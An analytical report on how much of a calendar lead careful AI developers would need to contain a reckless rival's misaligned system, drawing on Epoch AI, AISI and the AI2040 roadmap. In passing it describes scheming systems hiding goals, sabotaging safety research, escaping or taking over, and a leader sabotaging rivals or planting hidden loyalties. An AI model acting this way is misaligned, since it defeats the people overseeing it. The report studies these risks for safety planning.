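# How large a lead careful AI developers would need to contain a reckless developer's system

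## The problem and the ways to measure a lead

In the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, a lead is how far one developer's most capable system is ahead of another's, usually stated in months. Leads matter to researchers who study the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI because several companies are building systems near the limit of current capabilities, and some take more care over safety than others. If one company loses control of a dangerous system, the others may have to stop it with their own systems, and their chances of success depend partly on how far ahead they are.

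A careful developer is willing to devote time and computing power to making its systems safe before scaling them, which means training larger and more capable versions. A reckless developer scales without doing this safety work. People fear that it will produce a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The reckless developer may release such a system believing it is safe, or the system may escape during training. Containment means preventing a misaligned system built by someone else from causing a catastrophe, by blocking it, outcompeting it or shutting it down.

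### Why the least careful developer matters

Suppose that ten developers can build dangerous systems. Nine of them each run a 5% chance of losing control of one, the tenth runs a 50% chance, and the chances are independent. The probability that at least one developer loses control is then about 68%. If the nine careful developers solve their own safety problems completely, the probability falls only to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general problem: making one company's systems safe does not, by itself, make another company's system safe.

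Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives reasons to expect that at least one developer will be less careful than the rest. Once some developers can build AI agents that plan strategically, more will become able to, unless somebody works to prevent it. These newcomers will differ in their beliefs and incentives. Some will be overconfident about their systems, and others will tolerate more risk or operate where regulation and liability barely apply. Carlsmith suggests an analogy with the winner's curse, in which auctions tend to go to whoever most overestimates the prize. Similarly, the developer that releases a doubtful system will often be the one most optimistic about its safety.

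Assuming independence probably overstates the danger in one respect, because the difficulty of alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) is common to all developers. If alignment turns out to be easy, the tenth developer may well succeed without much effort.

Carlsmith's second worry is that developers who skimp on safety may scale faster, because resources that go into safety do not go into capability. The strongest systems could then end up with the least responsible companies. He does not treat this as settled, since responsible companies may also have more talent and money, and drug makers compete fiercely without an obvious collapse in safety standards. Still, a careful developer may not be in the lead, and the question of how large its lead must be arises only if it is.

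People disagree about what the leader should do with its position. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes an argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long pessimistic about alignment. MIRI argues that the first laboratory to succeed may need to perform a "pivotal act" that prevents the others from building an unaligned system, because a less careful laboratory may otherwise build one. CeSIA notes that this requirement is more controversial than the others it lists. Containment is a broader notion that covers both a single decisive act and a long defence shared by many companies and governments.

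Containment can succeed even if serious harm occurs. Carlsmith uses the word "correction" for cases in which people notice a system seeking power and prevent it from getting any. These cases range from trivial to very hard. A laboratory that sees its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can switch it off, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world may be very difficult to eradicate. His argument also supplies two thresholds of harm. The first is unintended power-seeking that does more than a trillion dollars of damage in total, and the second, far more severe, is the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity. Containment fails if the system's actions reach the second threshold or cause some other catastrophe from which people cannot recover. A trillion-dollar disaster that the defenders halt therefore counts as containment.

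Containment also has to last. Defenders who block or outcompete a system must keep succeeding for as long as it exists. Shutting it down solves the problem only until a reckless developer builds another.

### Calendar lead, capability gap and catch-up time

A company that is "six months ahead" may be ahead in more than one sense. The calendar lead is the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a web page that tracks freely available models, gives an exact way to calculate it. If a follower's model comes out on date D with score S on some index of ability, and T is the earliest date on which any leading model scored S or better, the lead is D − T.

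The capability gap is the difference in ability between leader and follower at one moment, measured on a stated scale. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing. It depends on the follower's speed, which the other two measures leave out.

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. On January 1, a leader scores 100 on some scale and a follower scores 94. The leader has been gaining one point a month, so it passed 94 six months earlier. It keeps that pace until the end of September, when it reaches 109. Its own AI systems then begin to speed up its research, and it gains four points a month for the rest of the year. The follower gains 1.25 points a month all year.

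| | First January | Second January |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 100 | 121 |
| Follower's score | 94 | 109 |
| Calendar lead | 6 months | 3 months |
| Capability gap | 6 points | 12 points |
| Catch-up time at 1.25 points a month | 4.8 months | 9.6 months |
| Catch-up time at 4 points a month | 1.5 months | 3 months |

Over the year the calendar lead has halved and the capability gap has doubled, so the follower is catching up by the first measure and falling behind by the second. Catch-up time could support either conclusion. If the follower has to continue at its old pace, it needs almost ten months to reach 121, but if it gets hold of whatever made the leader fast, it needs three. Much of the difference depends on diffusion, the progress a follower gains from the leader's work through publication, imitation, hiring or theft.

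Real measurements show the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index in June 2026, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't reflect that nine-point gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the gap in both months and points. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's own index. Its earlier measurement was three months and about 7 points.

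The choice of test matters as much as the choice of unit. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months for open models on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it notes that its data are imperfect and that poor hosting of the open models may exaggerate the difference. None of these tests measures the skills containment would need, such as finding and shutting down a hostile system. A lead in general ability is a stand-in for a lead in defence, and the two could differ a good deal.

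A given calendar lead represents the largest capability gap during a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. A takeoff could happen through a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates without more chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models this process and estimates a roughly 60% chance that it would compress three or more years of AI progress into one year or less. If three years of progress took one year, a six-month calendar lead would equal eighteen months of progress at the old pace.

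### The time condition and the strength condition

A lead is large enough only if it meets two conditions, one about time and one about strength. This report separates them for ease of explanation, but the division is not an established model, and the conditions overlap somewhat.

To meet the time condition, the lead must be long enough for the leader to make its own systems safe, detect the rival system, and respond to it. The safety work comes first because deploying misaligned defenders would only add to the problem. This work is part of the safety tax, which is the extra time or computing power a developer uses, or the performance it gives up, to make a system safe.

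The closest published relative of this condition comes from the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who model a contest between two power-seeking AI systems that come into existence at different times. In one version the earlier system (the leader) prepares a defence while the later one (the laggard) prepares an attack. Both first need the same period to become capable of either, so that period cancels out. The leader's defence is then ready after the defence time. The laggard's attack is ready after the lag plus the attack time. The attack succeeds only if

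lag time + attack time < defence time.

With a lag of six months and an attack that takes one month to prepare, the leader has seven months to finish its defence.

Replace the leader in this model with a careful developer and split its defence time into the three tasks, and the time condition becomes

safety work + detection + response ≤ lead + attack time.

A cautious plan would assume that the rival system could strike almost at once. The last term would then be close to zero, and the lead would have to cover everything.

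The sum can overstate or understate the lead needed. It assumes the tasks happen one after another, which overstates the lead because a developer can build monitoring tools while its safety work is still under way. Detection, however, cannot begin until somebody starts to build the system. If the leader can watch the rival's project during training, detection uses up part of the lead. If it learns of the system only after the system is loose, detection and response must both fit into the attack time, and a long lead helps only through whatever the leader prepared beforehand.

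The strength condition is that the defenders, once in place, must be strong enough to win. How strong that is depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much effort a defender needs to cancel one unit of an attacker's effort. If cancelling one unit takes three, defenders who merely match the attacker will lose. The defenders must at least keep the misaligned system from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, an advantage large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else, but they do not necessarily need one themselves. A commenter on the online essay *Six thoughts on AI safety* sets a severe standard, arguing that defenders would need a workable defence against every dangerous technology, and enough lead time to build it.

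To contain a reckless rival's system, a leading developer needs systems that are both trustworthy and strong enough, and it has to draw on the same lead for both. If it stops scaling to do safety work, its capability gap shrinks, and if it pauses for as long as the rival needs to catch up, the gap disappears. Its systems may be trustworthy by then but not strong enough to contain the rival's.

### A leader six months ahead

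Suppose a careful developer has a calendar lead of six months over a reckless follower when the leader's systems first become able to do most AI research themselves. Both companies initially advance at the same steady pace, and no ideas or technology spread between them, so the catch-up time is also six months. If the leader pauses for four months to work on safety, it has two months of lead left. If it continues at half speed for those four months, it has four months left but gets less safety work done. Self-improvement, theft or a late discovery of the follower's project would each change these figures.

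Six months is a planning figure, not a forecast. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by the political will behind them. Strong international cooperation might secure ten years for safety work and determined action by the US government one to three years, while a leading company acting on its own lead would have two to nine months. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes a plan for such a company, assumes that rivals will overtake it within one to twelve months. Under the plan, the company would spend most, but not all, of its lead before the handoff, the point at which a developer lets its AI systems take over safety research and strategic decisions. Those systems need some of the lead to proceed safely, so even in the simplest case the leader cannot spend all six months on its own safety work.

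A careful developer may still take large risks. The roadmap's responsible company would slow down for several months to reduce the risk, but it leans towards proceeding and accepts a large chance that its AI systems take over. By the roadmap's own account, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay on safety staff at AI companies, describes a far stricter regime, in which a developer would want to keep the chance of its AIs escaping over some initial period below 1%. The essay expresses doubt that developers will keep to that standard under competitive pressure. Most real companies could fall somewhere between that standard and no precautions at all.

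A company's place on this scale can also change over time. Carlsmith describes how a developer that would have spent more on safety from a secure position may take more risk when a competitor threatens it, which pushes the competitor to do the same. The leader in the example might be careful in January, with a six-month lead, and reckless by June, when the follower is a few weeks behind. A reckless developer might also become careful if a weak system tried to break out of its test environment, although Carlsmith expects that some would press on because they thought the risk was smaller or wanted the prize more.

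## How large leads are today and how they shrink

How much time a careful developer has depends on which rival is reckless. The best American companies lead open and Chinese models by roughly four to eight months, but they often lead one another by only weeks. These figures come from measurements of how far open models trail closed ones, how far Chinese companies trail American ones, and how long each leading model stays in front. No one measures the gap between careful and reckless developers directly, and these comparisons are poor substitutes, since a careful developer may publish its weights and the company with the best model may be reckless.

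### How far open models trail closed ones

The four-month lag for open-weight models comes from a May 2026 analysis by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the open model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they re-estimated the index many times from resampled data and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors the open model, and when they instead required its main score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

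The matching rule affects the measured lag because the frontier moves in steps. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. That is between OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, which scored about 150.5 in October 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored about 153.5 that November. The lag is 6.4 months counting from GPT-5 Pro and 5.0 months counting from Gemini 3 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through the data, which avoids choosing between the two models but can hide a sudden change in pace.

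Epoch AI expects its figure to understate the true gap, partly because closed developers do not always release their most capable models. A careful developer's real lead may therefore be longer than public comparisons show.

Hacking ability bears directly on containment, and researchers have measured it separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers two Chinese open-weight models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

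AISI also ran the models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier, so it was more than seven months behind on this test. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few such networks, and they lack the active defenders a real attacker would face.

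AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap is shorter than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, so open models had been catching up. They may have fallen somewhat further behind since then. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule. AISI later tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, jointly with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

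### The gap between American and Chinese companies

According to Epoch AI, every model to top its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. A December 2026 estimate in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* is that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The title of an online discussion of a CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, gives a slightly longer lag. A participant points out that outsiders cannot run some of the government's tests, which makes the result hard to check. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could reach nine months as chip export controls and measures against copying take effect.

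Other reports make the gap look far smaller. War on the Rocks, a security-policy outlet, cites a gap of 2.7% on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17% in 2023, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. These percentages are not comparable with a lag in months. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the ratings behind the 2.7% as 1,503 and 1,464. On Arena's chess-style scale, a difference of 39 points means that people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 to both ratings would reduce the percentage gap to 1.6% even though the votes were the same.

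A model that voters prefer 56% of the time can also be substantially more capable than its rival. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini at about that rate. GPT-5 scores more than four points higher on Epoch's index.

American companies think their lead over China limits how much care they can take. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that didn't slow down will pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before they felt comfortable slowing down, and none had a clear answer. She argues that fear of losing drives the debate more than measurements of the lead do.

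### How long a leader stays in front

A careful company at the frontier has a much shorter lead over its closest rivals. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top place on Epoch AI's index, and the median time they held it was about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for 352 days before that period, but no later model has led for 100 days.

The time a model holds the top place is an upper limit on its developer's calendar lead over the company that overtakes it, at least for released models. If a rival takes the top place after seven weeks, the former leader was at most seven weeks ahead of it. A careful company that paused for two months after reaching the top would usually find a newer model ahead of its own when it resumed.

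Epoch's count makes the frontier look more contested than it is, for two reasons. It tracks models rather than companies, so the next leader may come from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's own o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company kept the lead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. For example, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 displaced GPT-5.5 Pro by a single point in June 2026. By September OpenAI led again with GPT-6 Astra, at 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

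### What the months are worth

Converting a lag in time into a gap in capability requires a rate of progress. The top score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. The conversions below are this report's arithmetic and assume that both rates hold steady.

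| Calendar lead | Points on Epoch's index | Ratio of cyber task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | about 2 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | about 5 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 7 to 7.5 | 2.4 |
| 7 months | 8 to 9 | 2.8 |
| 9 months | 10.5 to 11 | 3.8 |

With a lead of four to seven months, the leader's systems could complete hacking tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's could. If the follower's systems could handle a task that takes an expert ten hours, the leader's could handle one that takes 18 to 28.

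The points column also helps explain an oddity in Epoch's results. Four months of progress corresponds to about five points, but Edwards and Emberson measured an average gap of eight, with a range of seven to 11. The six-month lag under their stricter rule fits the eight-point gap better.

Neither rate is stable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the doubling time for cyber tasks at about eight months, which would cut the ratios for four- and seven-month leads to 1.4 and 1.8. The models of April 2026 exceeded the 4.7-month trend, so the table may understate the capability gap that a recent lead produces. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, progress on Epoch's index became 90% faster in April 2024, so a four-month lead before then equaled only about half as many points.

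The table also leaves out how many copies of a system each developer can run. At advertised prices, AISI's longest test runs cost about $85 each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a follower could run about 70 copies of the cheaper model for the price of one copy of the other. However, these prices include profit margins, and the cheaper model got less far into the network. Whether many weak systems can beat a few strong ones depends on the task.

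### How rivals catch up

Followers rarely have to rediscover everything the leader knows. They can learn where to look from the leader's published papers, and sometimes just from the news that something works. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months with limited public information. Other developers imitated OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. One of the imitators, DeepSeek-R1, used perhaps a tenth of o1's computing power, although Epoch AI calls its estimate for o1 speculative.

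Copying a method still takes time. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a training run takes, and the leader keeps advancing while the follower trains. The follower must also work out which details matter. Epoch AI notes that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. They would have little need to do this if they could copy complete methods.

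Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. This probably shortens leads most within the United States, where frontier companies often hire from one another. It seems to help Chinese companies less. Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies also offer roughly an eighth of the pay and have fewer chips for experiments. A few senior people can still matter a great deal, though, and a count of researchers would not show their effect.

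A rival can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means prompting one model and training another on its answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that a developer can choose prompts to target specific skills. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cited Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions that Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes a similar disclosure about DeepSeek, whose employees allegedly wrote code to collect outputs and used disguised third-party routes to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

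Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, shortens leads whatever its legal status. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that American companies are calling a widely accepted industry technique theft. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reports that Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 describe how to do it, mainly targeting the step-by-step reasoning that costs the most to develop. This matters for containment because a reckless developer could copy the leader's skills without repeating the leader's safety work.

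How much time distillation saves is uncertain. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Small models absorb less of the original model's ability. On a competition mathematics test, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 29%. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the US advantage in computing power would give it a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts this lead by about half. Nobody has observed a world without distillation, so the estimate depends on how well its model converts computing power into time.

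Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a regular cycle of copying explains this steady gap better than independent invention would. But the gap would also stay steady if Chinese and American developers' computing power grew at similar rates, an explanation that Epoch AI weakly favours.

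Even if nobody copied the leader's outputs, followers would benefit because matching an existing level of ability takes less computing power over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, estimates how fast this requirement falls after a model first reaches a given level. For each level, it fits a line over time through the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. For models from 2023 to 2025, the requirement fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This can be much faster than the rate at which better methods advance the frontier.

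Suppose that the follower has a sixteenth of the leader's computing power, roughly China's position in the 80,000 Hours estimate. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls 16-fold a year, the follower can reach the leader's current level after 12 months. At 60-fold, it needs about eight months. At threefold, a lower rate that earlier work suggested, it needs two and a half years. These estimates ignore growth in the follower's own computing power, which would shorten all of these times.

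A reader replying to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong finds it plausible that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 60-fold a year, but thinks this rate overstates progress in the underlying methods. The reader also thinks a threefold yearly rate is too low. If followers tune their models to public tests, their scores will rise faster than their general ability, and a careful developer will have more time than the 60-fold rate implies.

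### When a rival steals the weights

A rival that steals a model's weights, or trained parameters, can skip the experiments and the training run, so its catch-up time for that model falls to roughly the time it takes to copy the files and set up the computers to run them. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion parameters, which would fill a terabyte at one byte each. An ordinary one-gigabit connection could copy that in a little over two hours.

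A leader whose model is stolen still has its staff, its training methods and whatever it has developed since, and it may have far more chips to run the model on. With 16 times as many chips, it could run about 16 times as many copies. But the stolen model could become dangerous in a reckless company's hands, even if its developer had made it safe. AISI notes that anyone with access to a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests, and that the developer can no longer monitor how people use it.

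A careful developer can reduce some of these losses by restricting access to its best models, which makes distillation harder, and by guarding its weights more closely. But restricting access reduces its revenue and does not stop staff from leaving.

### Lags from before automated research

All these measurements date from a period when people still did most AI research. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the help companies got from their own AI systems was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expects this to change within a few years. Companies with more chips could then run more AI systems as researchers and increase their lead, even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

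*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought that holds a stronger version of this view. This school expects any gap to keep growing once AI systems do the research, because the better system also improves itself faster. A lead of a few weeks could then become permanent. That conclusion requires the leader's discoveries to stay inside the company. If followers could still distil the leader's models or steal its weights, they would gain a better AI researcher each time they caught up, and their own research would speed up too.

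The data from 2023 to 2026 cannot show which effect would be stronger. The lag held steady at about seven months, which shows that while people did the research, leaking knowledge and falling costs roughly offset the leaders' advantage in chips.

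## How much of the lead goes on making the careful developers' own systems trustworthy

A careful developer has to make its own systems trustworthy before it can use its lead for anything else. The time this takes, known as the safety tax, determines how much of a lead of four to eight months remains for containment.

### Why containment has to wait for trust

Stopping a capable hostile system is dangerous work to delegate to AI. The careful developers' systems might have to break into other companies' networks, search for hidden data centres, help design weapons and build successors strong enough to stay ahead. A misaligned system with these jobs would start from a better position than the system it was meant to stop, because it would already be running on the careful developers' computers.

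For this reason Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the AI 2040 alignment roadmap, worry less about a system escaping than about one that stays inside the leading company. They worry most that such a system will secretly plant its own goals in the next generation of models, and second most that it will sabotage safety research.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a developer handing its AI systems virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks such as a rival's system, and making strategic decisions. People can no longer restrain the systems then, so the systems must have the right goals beforehand. The essay's target is systems that are about as good as top human experts at safety research and strategy, and that stay that way through the equivalent of decades of human work. They do not need to be perfect at the start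 if they are good enough to make each new generation more trustworthy than the last. The essay expresses fair confidence that such a starting point exists, but also concern that it may be very hard to reach.

Developers can start some defensive work before their systems are trustworthy by using what researchers call control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if a system tries to get round them. A controlled system can fix software flaws or help demonstrate a danger to governments, because people can check the results. But the work can go only as fast as people can check it, which may be too slow against a rival system that improves itself every week.

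### From preparation to handoff

The roadmap supplements AI 2040, a proposal by the nonprofit AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the proposal calls for delaying superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. In the proposal's main scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China strike a verified deal and spend a cautious decade solving alignment. The roadmap covers a harder case, Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a responsible company has only its own lead of one to twelve months to work with. Greenblatt and Larsen describe the roadmap as a very rough draft.

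The preparation phase has already begun. It lasts until AI makes a company's research staff more than three times as productive, or can do nearly all of the job that a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Until then, the systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research, and the company does not need to slow down.

During the second phase, mitigation and elicitation, the systems are capable enough that scheming becomes a serious concern. A scheming system hides its misaligned goals and behaves well until it has a chance to act on them. Elicitation means getting a system to work as well as it can, which is difficult in safety research because people often cannot tell a good answer from a plausible one. Researchers test their safeguards against systems that try to defeat them, deliberately build misaligned models to learn what corrects them, and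 write tests of how systems behave on tasks that are hard to check. Researchers learn little from the behaviour tests if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

The company pauses scaling when its systems could take over both AI research and safety research if they were trustworthy. It then uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. Greenblatt and Larsen would wait this long because stronger systems get more safety work done each month, so a month of lead is more useful later. They assume that, with safeguards in place, the risk up to this level of capability is low compared with the risk beyond it.

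Even if the safeguards might fail before that point, Greenblatt and Larsen think it is probably better to accept some risk of losing control than to stop early, because that leaves more time to make the handoff safe. They would stop earlier if the lead were unusually long. They might also slow down earlier if the rival depended mainly on stolen models and methods, because the rival would then slow down whenever the leader did, and the leader would lose almost none of its lead by taking the extra time.

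The company then hands over to systems about as capable as those it had when it paused, once they seem trustworthy enough, because more capable systems would be harder to align and better at hiding misaligned goals. Redwood Research's essay recommends the same choice, since systems that merely match top human experts could still work more than 30 times as fast. The roadmap predicts that real companies will do worse. They will keep scaling and put off a deliberate handoff until people can no longer follow what is happening, so that the AI systems end up in charge without anyone having decided it.

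### Why some of the lead must remain

After the handoff, the leader's systems must keep improving, remain trustworthy as they do so, and deal with competitors. Redwood Research measures the second of these burdens by comparing the effort it takes to keep systems trustworthy with the effort it takes to make them more capable. Call this ratio r. Suppose that a period of rapid self-improvement would take T months without any safety work, so the leader needs T(1 + r) months. A rival that begins L months later, has the same resources and skips the safety work finishes after L + T months. The leader stays ahead only if

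r × T < L.

If the period takes three months and the leader has one month of lead left, safety work can take no more than a third as much effort as capability work. If the two take equal effort, the leader needs three months of lead. Redwood Research's essay allows for safety work taking anywhere from almost no effort to ten times as much as capability work, and ten times as much would require a lead of 30 months.

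The essay's author nevertheless tentatively guesses that systems which start out well would manage the risks more than 90% of the time with about a month of lead. This is partly because they could gain more time along the way, for example by making deals with rivals, sabotaging them, or persuading governments to act.

Greenblatt and Larsen describe four end states in which nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence:

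1. The leader finds a way to align systems of any ability and shares it. Competitors adopt it if it is cheap enough.
2. The leader outruns everyone. This may be necessary if alignment stays expensive, because competitors would then refuse to pay for it. But a leader that pays a high safety tax could lose the race.
3. Governments stop the competitors, either by barring them from building such systems or by requiring everyone to use the expensive method.
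4. The leader sabotages its competitors, for example by hacking them or planting hidden loyalties in their systems. In the extreme case, it takes over the world.

Sharing a method is the gentlest of these options, but it is the least likely to work on a reckless developer, which by definition does not want to spend much on safety. Sabotage does not need that developer's consent, but it requires the leader to do some of the things people fear from a misaligned system.

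The roadmap is more pessimistic than Redwood Research's essay, since it treats a misaligned takeover as arguably the most likely outcome. If systems that start out well would succeed more than 90% of the time, most of the danger must come earlier. The company might fail to make its first systems trustworthy in a few months, or might not notice that it had failed.

### Decades of research in a few months

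Suppose a reckless rival is three months away from a software intelligence explosion. To stay ahead of it safely, the leader needs advances in areas such as machine learning and the philosophy of how agents should reason. This research would take human researchers between 25 and 125 years, which is 100 to 500 times as long as the three months available.

Nobody has measured how much research is needed. The range is based on a guess that the problem requires decades of progress. If the true figure were two years, the ratio would be only eight. The table shows how long the work would take at different speeds.

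| Speed relative to human researchers | 25 years of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 100 months | 500 months |
| 10 times | 30 months | 150 months |
| 30 times | 10 months | 50 months |
| 100 times | 3 months | 15 months |
| 500 times | 18 days | 3 months |

At 30 times human speed, even the smaller workload takes longer than the average American lead over Chinese models. At 100 times human speed, it takes exactly the three months available, leaving no time for mistakes.

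The argument that AI could work hundreds of times as fast as people rests on multiplying several advantages. AI systems might think 50 times as fast as people. A company might run the equivalent of 100,000 researchers instead of 1,000, which could speed up the work another 10 to 20 times. Working around the clock might triple the speed again. Together these would give a speed-up of 1,500 to 3,000 times, so an estimate of 500 already allows for considerable losses.

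However, these factors apply only to labour. Experiments also need computing power, and a training run takes just as long when researchers think faster. According to Redwood Research's essay, this will probably hold back safety research less than capability research, because safety research benefits more from extra thinking.

Human checking could be a tighter limit. Suppose people have to do a share h of the work at normal speed, and AI systems do the rest s times as fast. The overall speed-up is then

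1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If the AI systems work 500 times as fast as people and people do 10% of the work, the overall speed-up is just under tenfold. If people do 1%, it is about 83-fold. For a hundredfold speed-up, people can do at most 0.8% of the work, or about two and a half months out of 25 years. People who favour an early handoff similarly guess that AI help with checking could allow a tenfold speed-up but not a hundredfold one.

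The roadmap's own estimates for the period before the handoff are much lower. It estimates that while AI speeds up AI research 3 to 15 times, safety research will speed up only about threefold on average, because its results are harder to verify. One version of the estimate raises the speed-up in AI research to the power of 0.6, so a 15-fold speed-up there gives about a fivefold speed-up in safety research. Larsen's very uncertain range for the speed-up in AI research at the start of the pause is 5 to 100 times. By the same rule, safety research would go about 3 to 16 times as fast, and even at 16 times, 25 years of work would take 19 months.

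So if the workload is decades of research, the leader's systems must do most of it after the handoff. A leader with a six-month lead could pause for five months and, at 16 times human speed, complete nearly seven years of research. In the last month, after the handoff, it could complete another eight years at 100 times human speed, or about 42 years at 500 times. The total of 15 to 48 years covers the low end of the workload range but not the high end.

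These figures are also relevant to the argument in Redwood Research's essay that there is little reason to hand over to stronger systems just because they work 500 times as fast as people rather than 20 times. Its reasoning is that people will already have spent months making the handoff safe, so the time the AI systems take afterwards hardly matters. That is true if little work remains, but 25 years of work would take the slower systems 15 months and the faster ones 18 days. The author replies that the first systems could decide for themselves whether to build faster successors, and could study the question far more quickly than people could.

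If a company spends most of its lead on testing, its systems may no longer be able to finish the work in time. It would then have to train stronger ones, which would use up more of the lead and make the remaining work even more urgent.

### How the tax changes with capability

The calculations above treat the safety tax as constant, but it probably rises and then falls as systems become more capable. It may be low at first because systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would be hard for them to build up a large base of power or secretly run a leading AI laboratory. One could instead hide inside an AI company, but the company can look for that.

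Systems somewhat more capable than people are more worrying, because they could do far more damage and researchers would have little experience of aligning anything like them. AI may also automate capability research sooner than safety research, because its progress is easier to score. If so, dangerous systems would improve faster than the methods for making them safe, and making systems trustworthy would take more of the lead than at any other stage.

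For systems far beyond human ability, the extra work needed to make them safe may shrink again. By then researchers, or their AI systems, would have solved many of the general problems, and everyone would know more about which approaches are dangerous. It might also be easier to get agreement to do the extra work. A radically new kind of AI could make the earlier methods useless, though some of the experience would probably still apply.

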